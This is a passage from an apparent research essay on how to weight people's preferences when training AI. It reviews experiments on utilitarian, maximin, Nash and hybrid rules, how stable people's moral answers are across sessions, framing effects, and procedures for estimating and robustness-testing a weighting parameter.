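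In one problem, four workers ranked option C first, B second and A last. The fifth ranked A first, B second and C last. C beats B by four votes to one, but B is nobody's last choice. If first place is worth 1 point, second place s points and last place 0, C scores 4 and B scores 5s, so a planner who picks B must value second place at more than 0.8 of a point.

In the worked example, Y overtakes X when s is above 0.625, so a rule that mainly avoids last places picks Y.

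Planners who value second place highly may be giving priority to the unhappiest workers, or they may be utilitarians who believe a second choice is usually almost as good as a first. Ambuehl and Bernheim found evidence that planners guess at the strength of preferences. When the researchers removed an option that nobody would choose from the available choices but left it in the rankings, planners' decisions changed little. When the researchers removed it from the rankings too, planners often changed their choice between the remaining options, apparently because they had used the bad option to judge how good the others were.

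The rules planners used were fairly stable. A planner's choices about work predicted their choices about donating to political parties, although the mix of rules differed slightly between the two. People in general-population samples in the United States and Sweden chose much as the students did.

### Why different rules win

Part of the explanation is how much the total has to fall to help the worst-off. In the main health problem, lowering the total by 50 points raises the lowest group by 50. In the drink example, lowering it by 2 raises the less happy guest by 1. In the worked example, for every ten users, moving from X to Y lowers the total by 6 and raises the member of C by 4, while moving from Y to Z lowers it by another 8 and raises that person by only 1. The health and drink problems therefore suggest that many people would reject X, but they are weaker evidence that people would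 go on to Z. The participants in Seoul gave up more to help the worst-off, but they were sharing out pain, and people may protect someone from harm more readily than they would improve that person's chatbot answers.

Which rule wins also depends on which rules the researchers compare. Maximin won the drink study, which didn't test the Nash rule. The Nash rule won the main health problems, but there it selected the same proposal as maximin. The utilitarian rule does best when the only alternative is maximin. Moore and colleagues cite an experiment by Bruner in which participants maximised the total rather than the lowest share. When Frohlich and Oppenheimer also offered their students a rule with a floor, most groups chose it.

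These results also depend on the choice of zero, because the Nash rule does. Suppose each group in the health study already had 50 units of the benefit, and the proposals listed totals instead of gains. One proposal would then leave the groups with 151, 151 and 51 units, and the other would leave each group with 101. The first would have the larger product, 1,162,851 against 1,030,301, so the Nash rule would agree with the sum. The proposals would have the same effects as before, and participants might well make the same choice, but the researchers would have to count that choice as evidence against the Nash rule.

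How to interpret these choices also depends on whether the numbers stand for utilities or for goods. The health study listed quantities of goods (dollars, days, minutes and years). A utilitarian may think that the first 50 minutes saved help someone more than the next 50. If benefit grows with the logarithm of the minutes, maximizing total benefit gives the same choice as the Nash rule. Someone who prefers 51 for everyone may therefore still want the greatest total welfare. This explanation is less likely for the drink study, which reported enjoyment directly, though participants may still have treated points of enjoyment like a good to share out.

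Results also vary with who takes part. Gates and colleagues recount a dispute that began in 2004, when Engelmann and Strobel found that participants often chose the option with the largest total. Fehr and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2006 with people from outside economics, who chose it far less often. The health study selected its participants with a quiz on reading the charts, which only 646 of 3,239 online workers passed.

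AI models are a doubtful substitute for asking people. Moore and colleagues gave GPT-4 the health problems without descriptions of the charts. Where the Nash and utilitarian rules disagreed, it picked the Nash choice in 63 of 72 answers and never the utilitarian one, but where the rules agreed, it picked their shared choice in only 16 of 40. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models' judgments of whether their own share of a pirate treasure was acceptable with the answers of 150 people. The seven main models matched individual people's answers 55% to 67% of the time, and the more advanced reasoning models did no better than the smaller ones.

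None of these experiments was about how to weight raters' feedback in AI training, and none included a very small minority. The worst-off person or group made up half of those affected in the drink study, a third in the health and money studies, and at least a fifth in the other two, whereas group C is only a tenth of users.

| Study | Task | Stakes | Options offered | Rule that won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
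| Gates and colleagues | Serve one drink to two guests | Hypothetical | Four drinks, with each guest's enjoyment | Maximin, with the sum almost level when participants were players |
| Moore and colleagues | Choose a health proposal for three equal groups | Hypothetical | Three proposals, with gains in money, time or years | Nash rule |
| Ueshima and Kameda | Divide money among three strangers | Real payments to the strangers | A larger total, or a higher minimum with less spread | Mixture of the minimum and the total |
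| Zoh and colleagues | Assign time in an ice-water test | Participants believed the harm could be real | A long spell for one person, or shorter spells for three or four | Close to maximin, with some tolerance for differences |
| Ambuehl and Bernheim | Assign work to five people | Real for some groups | Three options, with each person's ranking | Points for rank, often favouring compromises |

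## Whether people give the same answer twice

Most experiments on pooling rules question each person on a single day, but a developer who wants to rely on the answers needs to know whether the same people would give them again. An answer can change because time has passed, the wording or list of options is different, the choice now has real consequences, or the person has thought about it more. Random changes largely cancel out across many people, but changes in the same direction can turn a majority into a minority.

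### Repeating a choice over two weeks

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions of 60 choices each over two weeks. Six of the choices appeared in every session, in a different layout each time. In one of these six, Patient A would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependents. Patient B would gain 20 years and had one dependent, but had waited longer and could work more after the transplant. Participants chose A 63% of the time.

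Response instability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated question that differ from their usual answer. It was about 1% or less in cases where almost everyone agreed. For controversial cases, the paper's abstract gives an average of 10–18%, while its main text gives 10–15%. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger of the two studies never changed an answer to a repeated case.

Close calls seem to explain the changed answers better than carelessness does. Participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual one, and when asked to confirm a choice, they went back less than 2% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each participant gave each fact about the patients, then used these weights to score the patients. In controversial cases, answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer together. Some of these participants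 may have been indifferent between the patients, in which case switching wouldn't mean they had changed their minds.

The researchers also fitted a separate decision model to each session. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible cases, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. People seem to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers, but part of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from fitting each model to just 60 choices. Even for a simulated person who followed a fixed rule, the session models agreed only 89% of the time.

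A much larger follow-up study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), recruited 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20%, depending on the case. Someone who tossed a coin every time would score about 34% over six answers, not 50%, because the more frequent answer would count as their usual one. Instability in the hardest cases was therefore more than half what guessing would produce. Ordinary raters may be even less stable, since people who drop out or fail attention checks probably answer less consistently than those who stay.

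Two decision models fitted to the same person also agreed less when the sessions were further apart, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Keswani and colleagues then compared the 153 people whose answers and models were both in the less stable half with the 147 whose answers and models were both in the more stable half. Prediction error was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group when the researchers trained a separate model on each person's choices, and 5 points higher when they trained one language model on everybody's. In three of four tests, errors for the unstable group also grew as time passed after training.

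No model could avoid all of this error. If someone departs at random from their usual answer 20% of the time, a model that always predicts the usual answer will still be wrong 20% of the time.

### What random flips do to a majority

Suppose 70% of people favour a principle, and each answer flips at random with probability 0.10. A person's answers at two sittings differ if exactly one of the answers flips, which happens 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 18% of the time. Even so, the observed support at either sitting is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 66%, only four points below the true level.

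In general, flips with probability f turn a true share s into

f + (1 − 2f) × s

For any f below one half, the expected observed share lies between the true share s and 50%, so in a large sample random flips can shrink a majority but not reverse it. A developer who has asked everyone twice can also correct for the flips. If a share d of people contradict themselves, then 1 − 2f = √(1 − 2d). For example, if d is 18% and the observed share is 66%, then 1 − 2f is 0.8, f is 0.10, and the true share is (0.66 − 0.10) / 0.8 = 70%.

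In one case that Boerstler and colleagues discuss, participants chose Patient A 52.9% of the time. The small sample is a better reason to doubt that this narrow lead means much than the one they give, which is that individual answers are unstable. Random flips at the rate they observed would only have reduced a true share of 54% to 53%, whereas the standard error with 52 people is about 5 points.

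Flips are a much bigger problem when a developer needs to know about individuals, particularly those in a minority. Of the 34% who answer against the principle in the example, about a fifth actually favour it. The problem grows as the group gets smaller. In the worked example, only members of group C prefer policy Z to policy Y, so a developer might try to find them by asking everyone which of the two they prefer.

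| Chance that an answer flips | People who contradict themselves at two sittings | Observed support when true support is 70% | Apparent members of C who belong to A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 68% | 32% |
| 10% | 18% | 66% | 50% |
| 20% | 32% | 62% | 69% |

At a flip rate of 10%, half of the apparent group C consists of people from A and B. Even if the developer then measures everyone's utilities perfectly, the apparent group averages 6 under Y, while the real group C averages 5. The apparent group also averages 6 under Z, so maximin no longer ranks Z above Y. Asking the question three times and taking each person's more common answer reduces the share of people from A and B in the apparent group from 50% to 21%.

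Random flips also distort the measured strength of preferences. If a person departs from their usual answer 6% of the time, a Bradley–Terry fit to their answers gives a score gap of 2.75. If they depart from it 20% of the time, the gap is 1.39. A developer who treats these gaps as welfare gives the steadier person about twice the influence, even if that person was only less tired.

All of this assumes that flips are independent and equally likely in both directions. If a new wording instead made 30% of the principle's supporters switch and moved nobody the other way, support would fall from 70% to 49%. Asking the new question twice might not reveal the problem, because people could answer it the same way both times.

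### Repeating choices about who gets what

In kidney cases, people judge which patient deserves priority, not how to distribute benefits among groups. In three studies, participants answered the same questions more than once, and these questions were closer to the choice between pooling rules.

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, had students in Zurich make 117 choices about dividing real money between themselves and another person, then repeat them three months later. The researchers sorted them into three types. About 40% were strongly altruistic and about 50% moderately so. The other 10% would pay to reduce the income of someone who was ahead of them. Neither the sizes of the types nor their attitudes to dividing money changed significantly, and 76% of the 160 students analysed stayed in the same type. Random sorting in these proportions each time would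 have kept about 42% in the same type.

Bruhin and colleagues used the students' types to predict how they would behave in a different game, where they could repay another player's trust. Type and background information together explained 34.9% of the variation in behaviour, and adding estimates for each individual raised this only to 37.4%. The researchers suspect that the individual estimates partly fit noise. When they sorted the students into two or four types instead of three, the types' characteristics changed significantly between sessions. A developer who clusters raters could also choose the number of clusters by testing whether the clusters' characteristics stay stable between sessions.

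For *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation* (2025), Fang, Su and Wu asked 500 adults in China to compare health programmes. One question was how many people would have to gain ten healthy years each to match a programme that gave 100 people one healthy year each. Someone who cares only about the total would say ten. Two weeks later, 242 of them answered again. Their answers were stable when the gains per person were small, but much less so when the gains were 20 or 50 years. For those larger gains, the intraclass correlation was below 0.5, meaning less than half of the variation in answers reflected lasting differences between people.

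*An experimental investigation of social risk preferences for health* (Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen, 2023) repeated several questions within a single session. The participants, 146 students and recent graduates in Rotterdam, decided how long two groups of people would live. They made the same choice both times in 80% of the repeated two-option questions. By the formula above, that is a flip rate of about 11%, similar to the rates in the kidney studies. People are unlikely to revise their values in the middle of a session, so ordinary noise could account for much of the instability that other researchers find over days or weeks.

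Answers were most stable, at 88%, on questions about fairness in Peter Diamond's sense. Participants could either let one group live 40 years and the other 30, or give both groups an equal chance of being the longer-lived one. About 82% of choices favoured the equal chance. When participants decided how many years to transfer from the better-off group to the worse-off one, 77% of repeated answers matched exactly.

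The kidney results apply best to raters' ordinary work, which also involves choosing between two options, often when the choice is close. They apply less well to choices between rules. For a person who finds policy X intolerable for group C, the choice isn't close, and they may reject X every time. The choice between Y and Z is closer, so answers may be less stable. None of these studies tested this by asking people to choose between pooling rules on different days. In the harvesting game, participants reconsidered their principle only a few minutes later, after their position had changed.

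### Different words and different menus

The Moral Machine survey about self-driving cars suggested that people wanted cars to favour women over men and the young over the old. Bigman and Gray (2020) replied in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the survey had forced people to choose between lives. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to choose from either two options or three, the third being to treat both groups equally. When given two options, 87.7% chose to save women over men, but when given three, 97.9% chose equal treatment.

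These answers are consistent, because someone who ranks equal treatment first, saving women second and saving men last would give both. The two-option answers alone could wrongly suggest that people want cars to consider gender. A forced choice between the utilitarian rule and maximin can mislead in the same way.

Wording is a more serious problem. In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues defend the method of their Moral Machine survey and point out that the first two options in Bigman and Gray's first study mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. The third could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill" members of both groups. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral version in a second study, where the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering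 personal features. On half the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 points lower than in the first study. Some of that drop may come from the use of a different online panel. Even so, 92.6% wanted cars to ignore gender.

Paulo and Bigman argue that people can understand equal treatment in different ways, and prefer the term "impartiality". A self-driving car could treat two groups equally by choosing at random, or by ignoring who belongs to which group and saving the larger number of people.

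Compromises attract people in other dilemmas too. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 307 two-option dilemmas and added to each a compromise and an option that changed the terms of the conflict. The two new options together received about 60% of human choices, modestly more than the 50% expected by chance. The compromise alone received 35–38%, well above the 25% expected by chance. It was rarely popular in dilemmas from film plots about safety and security, where people preferred a more decisive answer.

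Even the range of possible answers can affect which one people give. In the Chinese health survey, participants chose their final answer from a drop-down list and tended to pick the larger numbers on whichever list they saw. In earlier experiments on pooling rules, neutral labels may have weakened the effect of the veil of ignorance, and charts changed how often people chose the Nash rule's option. A repeat test with the same materials would not detect these effects.

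### Hypothetical and real stakes

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) compared what people say they would do in a moral dilemma with what they do. The 208 participants first said whether they would sacrifice one person to save five in hypothetical dilemmas. They then chose whether to let five mice get an electric shock or give the shock to a single mouse instead. For some participants, this choice was also hypothetical. Others sat in front of what they believed was a working machine, although no mouse received a shock.

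Participants were twice as likely to refuse to shock the single mouse in the hypothetical version as in the real one. Their earlier answers about people didn't predict what they did with the real mice, but did predict some of their thoughts and feelings about the decision. A difference this large could reverse a majority, since at that ratio, if 60% of people refused in a survey, only 30% would refuse in practice.

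The experiment can't show how many people would have acted against their own answer, because no participant faced both versions of the mouse dilemma. The failed prediction also used answers about human deaths to predict choices about shocking mice. Colman, Gold and Pulford point out this change of victims and harm in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, and note that they had already compared real and hypothetical dilemmas. Bialek (2019) rejects the broader conclusion that hypothetical dilemmas teach us little.

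For pooling rules, the direction of the shift matters as much as its size. Real stakes made people more willing to harm one to spare five, which is the utilitarian choice. But the worst outcome is the same either way, as in the footbridge dilemma, so maximin ranks the two options equally. The experiment therefore doesn't suggest that people who choose Z in a survey would choose X for real users. It is still a reason for a developer to test the rule with people who will have to use the resulting model, since their choices might shift in a way that repeating the survey wouldn't reveal.

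### When a change might be learning

People may also change an answer because they have thought about it. After answering the Moral Machine's dilemmas, users could see an estimate of their priorities on nine sliders and correct it. More than 99% of those who saw the sliders, or 585,531 people, moved at least one. Strong preferences, such as saving more lives and saving the young, mostly survived. The clearest change concerned social status. Users had tended to save high-status people in the dilemmas, but their most common answer on the sliders was to treat everybody alike. Awad and colleagues think these users would be unhappy if a car acted on the bias in their original choices.

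That case looks like an improvement, but most are harder to judge. Keswani and colleagues ask which preference an AI model should follow when a person's moral preferences change: the earlier one, the later one, a combination of the two, or neither. The answer depends on why they changed, and choices alone often don't reveal that. Participants with stable answers, for example, relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, which would make their earlier answers a better guide because they were based on more facts, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make the later answers better.

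Other participants considered many facts throughout and kept contradicting themselves. Keswani and colleagues suggest that some may not have formed a view yet, and that a developer should keep asking them. Others may believe that each case deserves a fresh look, in which case the developer could follow their current judgements while pointing out the contradictions.

A series of answers can help distinguish a lasting change from random flips. Suppose someone chooses option A three times and then option B three times. If their preference is constant and their flip rate is 10%, this series has a probability of 0.1³ × 0.9³, or about 0.07%. If their preference changed halfway, the probability is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Someone who is torn and picks at random would produce the series 1.6% of the time. Six answers can therefore give strong evidence that something changed, but they can't show whether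 it was the person's values, mood or fatigue.

Training methods have to assume an explanation for why people's answers change. Some give recent choices more weight, which makes sense if people are learning but not if they are getting tired. Others treat unexpected answers as noise, and might discard a sincere change of mind. Methods that choose each new question based on previous answers face a similar problem. In simulations in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), one of the two such methods tested still beat random questions when answers were noisy only in close calls. After a drastic change of preference in cases with many features, both did the same as random questions or worse, because they relied on outdated answers.

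Averaging the old and new preferences can also favor one over the other. Suppose someone supports maximin in the first session and the utilitarian rule in the second. In the weighted mixture of average and minimum, maximin corresponds to a λ of 0 and the utilitarian rule to a λ of 1, so the midpoint is 0.5. In the worked example, that setting selects Z, as maximin does, so the person's later view would have no effect on the chosen policy.

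Keswani and colleagues want researchers to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. A developer could show people their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by and why. Someone who says "I hadn't noticed that group C gets almost nothing" has given a reason to follow the later answer, while someone who says "I was rushing" has given a reason to ignore the rushed answer. But people can invent explanations afterwards, and they may defend their latest answer only because it is the one they remember.

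## Whether people's choices should set the weighting, and how to use them

A developer might survey a large sample, repeat the questions, and find steady support for a hybrid rule with λ at about 0.7, where λ is the weight on average utility and the remaining weight is on the utility of the worst-off group. The developer would still need a reason to train on that value instead of one that a philosopher or its own staff prefer.

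### The case for asking people

Even if somebody discovered the true moral theory, and it supported maximin, other people would still disagree. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) follows Rawls in doubting that evidence and argument alone could persuade them. A developer who trained AI on the theory anyway would be imposing it on them, and Gabriel argues that with a powerful technology this could become a form of domination. He concludes that the main task is to find principles that people with different moral views can accept as fair.

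Gabriel suggests three places to look for principles: existing agreement across cultures, for example on human rights; the principles people would choose behind a veil of ignorance; and democratic methods such as voting and public discussion. When people vote for a principle, they actually endorse it, and he thinks this can make the principle binding in a way that a good argument for it can't.

A typical survey falls well short of the process Gabriel wants, which is fair and inclusive, gives detailed guidance, and leads to principles that people can sustain over time. If a thousand people spend ten minutes on a questionnaire, their answers are better seen as evidence about which rules the public might accept than as an endorsement on everyone else's behalf.

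Some evidence suggests that people will accept a procedure even when they dislike its result. In an online survey, about 1,000 Americans considered seven ways of settling social policy, including democracy, expert debate and maximising happiness. For each method, they imagined that a future society of intelligent, well-meaning people had used it and reached the opposite of their own view on abortion. Average support was still positive for every method except following the views of friends and family. However, the sample wasn't nationally representative, people tend to agree with statements in surveys, and most respondents expected each method to bring society closer to their own views.

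A follow-up survey of another 1,000 Americans asked how to choose the instructions for powerful AI systems. Letting the company decide was very unpopular. Letting users decide was popular for a personal assistant, but less so for an AI that advises governments. In every setting, people responded well to an AI that considers many possible outcomes and picks the best one for society. But that instruction doesn't define what is best for society when groups want different things, which a pooling rule has to do. Gabriel similarly worries that in codes of AI ethics, agreement on a word like "fairness" can hide disagreement about what it requires.

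### What people's choices can't show

Even unanimous support for a rule wouldn't prove that it is just. Most people once accepted practices that now look like serious injustices, and Gabriel himself warns against tying AI too closely to the morality of the present. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik distinguish combining moral considerations from combining different people's views, and a survey helps directly only with the second.

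A defender of surveys can accept that the public may be mistaken and reply that the developer's staff may be just as mistaken. The developer can also set limits that no majority may override, such as a guarantee of usable medical information for every language group, and can repeat the survey as views change.

Some defenders also argue that many people judge better than a few. Conitzer and colleagues say this about questions of fact, where input from diverse people makes missing something important less likely. For moral questions, Seth Baum objects in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that "better" needs a standard, and the argument is circular if that standard is the crowd's own view.

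Another objection is that people adapt to their circumstances. Gabriel notes that people who face poverty or discrimination may lower their hopes to avoid disappointment. In the worked example, suppose the members of group C are used to poor answers in their language and rate policy X at 4, but would rate it at 1 if they knew what other users receive. With λ at 0.7, X then scores 6.6 and Y scores 6.3, so the hybrid rule selects X and no longer protects group C.

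A developer can reduce this problem by showing people what other groups receive before asking for ratings, and by checking the ratings against facts, such as whether the medical answers were correct. But someone then has to decide which ratings to correct, and could use that power to dismiss inconvenient ones. Publishing the results with and without the corrections would show how much difference the corrections make.

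The experiments on distributive rules also concerned trees, money, drinks and pain, so their results may not apply to chatbot answers. Findings that recur across several settings are more likely to apply. One is that many people reject the largest total when it leaves somebody very badly off. Results on maximin vary too much between experiments to supply a value of λ, but the experiments can help a developer decide which options to include in a survey about actual model responses.

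### Decisions that come before the survey

Seth Baum's main argument is that anyone who builds an AI system on society's views must first make three ethical decisions, which he calls standing (whose views count), measurement (how to identify those views) and aggregation (how to combine them).

The method used to measure people's values can affect the result. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learns from her driving will speed, while one based on how she thinks she ought to drive will save energy. Either could be said to follow her true view. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future, in which the estimated rates ranged from −6% to infinity, partly because the researchers used different methods.

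A survey could ask the public about all three decisions, but someone would still have to choose the respondents, write the questions and decide how to count the answers. Baum compares this to voting on who gets to vote. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Children, future generations and animals have even less chance of being asked.

Baum concludes that consulting society can at most reduce how far designers impose their own views. That reduction may still be worthwhile. As Baum recognises, a developer who adopts the utilitarian rule without asking anyone also has to decide whose utility counts and how to measure it. His argument therefore gives developers little reason to ignore the public, but it does give them a reason to publish these decisions and test whether different ones would change the result.

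If opinion determines how an AI system behaves, people have a reason to manipulate it. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum argues that some manipulation is good and some is bad, so society needs ethics to distinguish them and governance to act on that distinction. An honest campaign for a neglected group and a company's campaign for the rule that suits its product could both change a survey's result.

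### Voting on how to vote

If a developer asks people to vote on the pooling rule, another rule has to combine their votes. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three options. The Borda count picks one option, instant runoff (which eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes) picks another, and a method based on majority contests picks the third. If the options were the utilitarian rule, maximin and a hybrid, the developer would have to choose a voting method, then a way of choosing that method, and so on.

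One idea is to look for a rule that would choose itself. *Self-selective social choice functions* describes Koray's 2000 theorem that, among voting rules that treat all options alike and respect unanimity, only dictatorships always select themselves. However, *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) finds that when there is a strong Condorcet winner (roughly, an option that beats every other in a majority vote), majority voting is the only democratic rule that selects itself.

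Welfare functions pass this test too easily. Suppose people judge each rule by the policy it would select. The utilitarian rule selects X, which has the highest average utility, and maximin selects Z, which has the highest minimum utility. Each rule would therefore select itself if it were used to choose between the two, so the test can't be used to decide between them.

The problem is less severe if everyone has a preferred value of λ and likes other values less the further away they are. The median preferred value then beats any other in a majority vote. Feffer (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, also notes that the median is hard to shift by exaggerating when opinions vary along a single dimension. But using the median counts everyone equally and ignores how strongly they feel. If people vote in their own interest, the median will be a value that selects X, because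 70% of them are in group A.

Dietrich (2005), in *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial*, asks each person which rule is right, works out what each rule would choose, and takes the outcome with the most support. Suppose 40% of people favour the utilitarian rule, 30% the Nash rule, 20% a floor of 4 and 10% maximin. If people elected a rule, the utilitarian rule would win and select X. Dietrich's method selects Y, because the Nash rule and the floor of 4 both choose Y and together have the support of half the people.

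People can cheat by naming whichever rule leads to their favourite policy, so Dietrich suggests asking about rules before anyone knows which decision they will be used for. His method doesn't account for how similar the options are, and he defends it only for cases where we shouldn't assume that some options are closer together than others. If 40% of people favoured rules that lead to X, 25% to Y and 35% to Z, the method would select X, even if nearly everyone found Y acceptable.

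People may also care about the rule itself as well as its result. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, treat a decision as a combination of the information people supply, the rule and the outcome, and a person can object to any part of it. Their central example can be adapted to a choice between X and Z, made before anyone knows how badly C does under X:

- Ann accepts whatever a certain hybrid rule would choose, which is X if C's loss is small and Z if it is large.
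- Bob accepts only decisions made with the utilitarian rule, which chooses X either way.
- Carol accepts only decisions made with maximin, which chooses Z either way.

The utilitarian rule satisfies Ann and Bob if the loss is small, and maximin satisfies Ann and Carol if it is large, but no single rule satisfies two people in both cases. Abramowitz and Mattei call it counterfactual deception when a developer waits for the data and then announces whichever rule pleases more people. The developer would tell Bob that it was using the utilitarian rule, even though it would have dropped that rule if the data had been different. It would actually be using the hybrid, which only Ann accepts. Abramowitz and Mattei warn that Dietrich's method can mislead people like Bob in the same way. A developer can avoid this by publishing the full rule in advance, including any conditions under which it switches.

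The data can also help select a rule. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, 2025) split the people surveyed into two random halves, apply each candidate rule to both, and choose the rule whose two results agree best. Someone must first decide which rules are acceptable, because a rule that ignored the data and always gave the same answer would otherwise win. Berker and colleagues argue that a fixed selection method also makes it harder for a powerful actor to change the rules for its own benefit.

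For pooling rules, though, this method would tend to favour the utilitarian rule, because averages are less noisy than minimums. In the earlier example with 200 ratings per policy, two independent samples would rank Y and Z differently about 26% of the time under maximin and about 1% under the utilitarian rule. Maximin's lower reliability is useful to know about, but it doesn't affect which rule is fairer.

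### A procedure for using the answers

All these methods start from some decision that nobody voted on. A developer can still limit how much depends on it by treating survey answers as a rough estimate of λ and checking whether the training decision changes within the margin of error:

1. Publish in advance whom the survey will cover, how it will combine answers, and how the result will determine the model.
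2. Include hybrid rules as well as the utilitarian rule and maximin, and illustrate each with actual model responses.
3. Give randomly chosen people different wordings and charts, and count any difference in their answers as part of the uncertainty.
4. Ask the same people again a few weeks later, because answers to close calls often change.
5. Report the results for each group as well as for everyone together.
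6. Test whether the chosen policy changes anywhere within the plausible range of λ.

People don't need to understand λ to take part. They can choose between two policies, one with a higher average and one with a higher minimum. Let a be the amount by which the second policy lowers the average, and g the amount by which it raises the minimum. Someone following the weighted mixture picks the second policy when

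λ < g / (g + a)

Suppose a person would give up 0.5 points of average utility to raise the minimum by 2, but wouldn't give up 1 point for the same gain. The first answer puts λ below 0.8 and the second above 0.67. A few more questions would narrow the range and show whether the mixture describes the person's choices at all, since someone who wants a floor may give answers that don't fit any λ.

Reporting by group is important because a single pooled figure can hide a minority's opinion. Feffer and two colleagues analysed a method that averages people's preferences and found that a minority making up 30% of the population gets its way in less than 30% of decisions, and in almost none if its preferences are nearly opposite to the majority's. In the worked example, suppose the estimates of λ are 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.3 for C. The population-weighted average is 0.71, while giving the three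 groups equal weight produces 0.57. Y wins under both averages, though only narrowly under the second, but Z wins under C's own estimate.

The sixth step compares the policies' scores across the plausible range:

| λ | X | Y | Z | Selected policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.84 | 6.08 | 6.00 | Y |
| 0.7 | 5.48 | 6.26 | 6.00 | Y |
| 0.8 | 6.12 | 6.44 | 6.00 | Y |
| 0.9 | 6.76 | 6.62 | 6.00 | X |

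If the survey puts λ between 0.6 and 0.8, the developer can train Y without knowing the exact value. If the range is 0.7 to 0.9, the developer still can't tell whether to train X or Y, because the better option changes from Y to X at about 0.87.

The utilities are uncertain too. If C's true utility under Y is 4 instead of 5, Y wins only when λ is between 0.74 and 0.81, so an estimate of 0.6 to 0.8 is no longer enough to determine whether Y wins. A developer should therefore vary the utilities and the definitions of the groups along with λ, because even a precise estimate of λ doesn't make a result robust if it holds for only one set of utilities.

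### When the estimate leaves the choice open

The developer can gather more data. If the range from 0.7 to 0.9 comes only from sampling error, roughly doubling the number of respondents would bring its upper end down to the threshold of 0.87, as long as its centre stayed at 0.8. More respondents wouldn't help if the range came from different wordings, because a larger sample would only measure each wording's effect more precisely. The developer would then need to find out why the wordings produce different answers, for instance by asking people to explain their choices.

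A developer could also choose the policy that does tolerably well under every plausible λ. For λ between 0.7 and 0.9, Y is never more than 0.14 points behind the best policy, while X can be 0.78 behind. Y also has the highest score in the middle of the range, so a developer could reasonably choose it without further research. With many candidate policies, a small portfolio like those described earlier would make such a policy easier to find. Minimising the largest possible shortfall is itself a rule for settling disagreement, so the developer should announce it in the first step.

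The developer may also be able to offer several models. If every group could use its favourite policy, average utility would be 8.3 and the minimum would be 6. The average would be higher than under any single policy, and the minimum would match Z's. Two models would achieve most of this:

| Models offered | A | B | C | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 9 | 7 | 5 | 8.2 | 5 |
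| X and Z | 9 | 6 | 6 | 8.1 | 6 |
| Y and Z | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.9 | 6 |

For any λ below about 0.91, the best pair of policies is X and Z, even though Y is the best single policy for much of that range. An estimate of 0.7 to 0.9 for λ is therefore precise enough to choose which two policies to offer, but not which one to offer alone.

These figures assume that users can recognise the model that suits them and that the developer can afford to maintain both. Separate models also fit the view in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) that the right principles may vary somewhat with the practice and the local context. They are less suitable when one person's model affects other people. Some preferences are about how others should live, and Gabriel points out that some are malicious. A public agency that must give every resident the same advice also still has to choose between X and Y.
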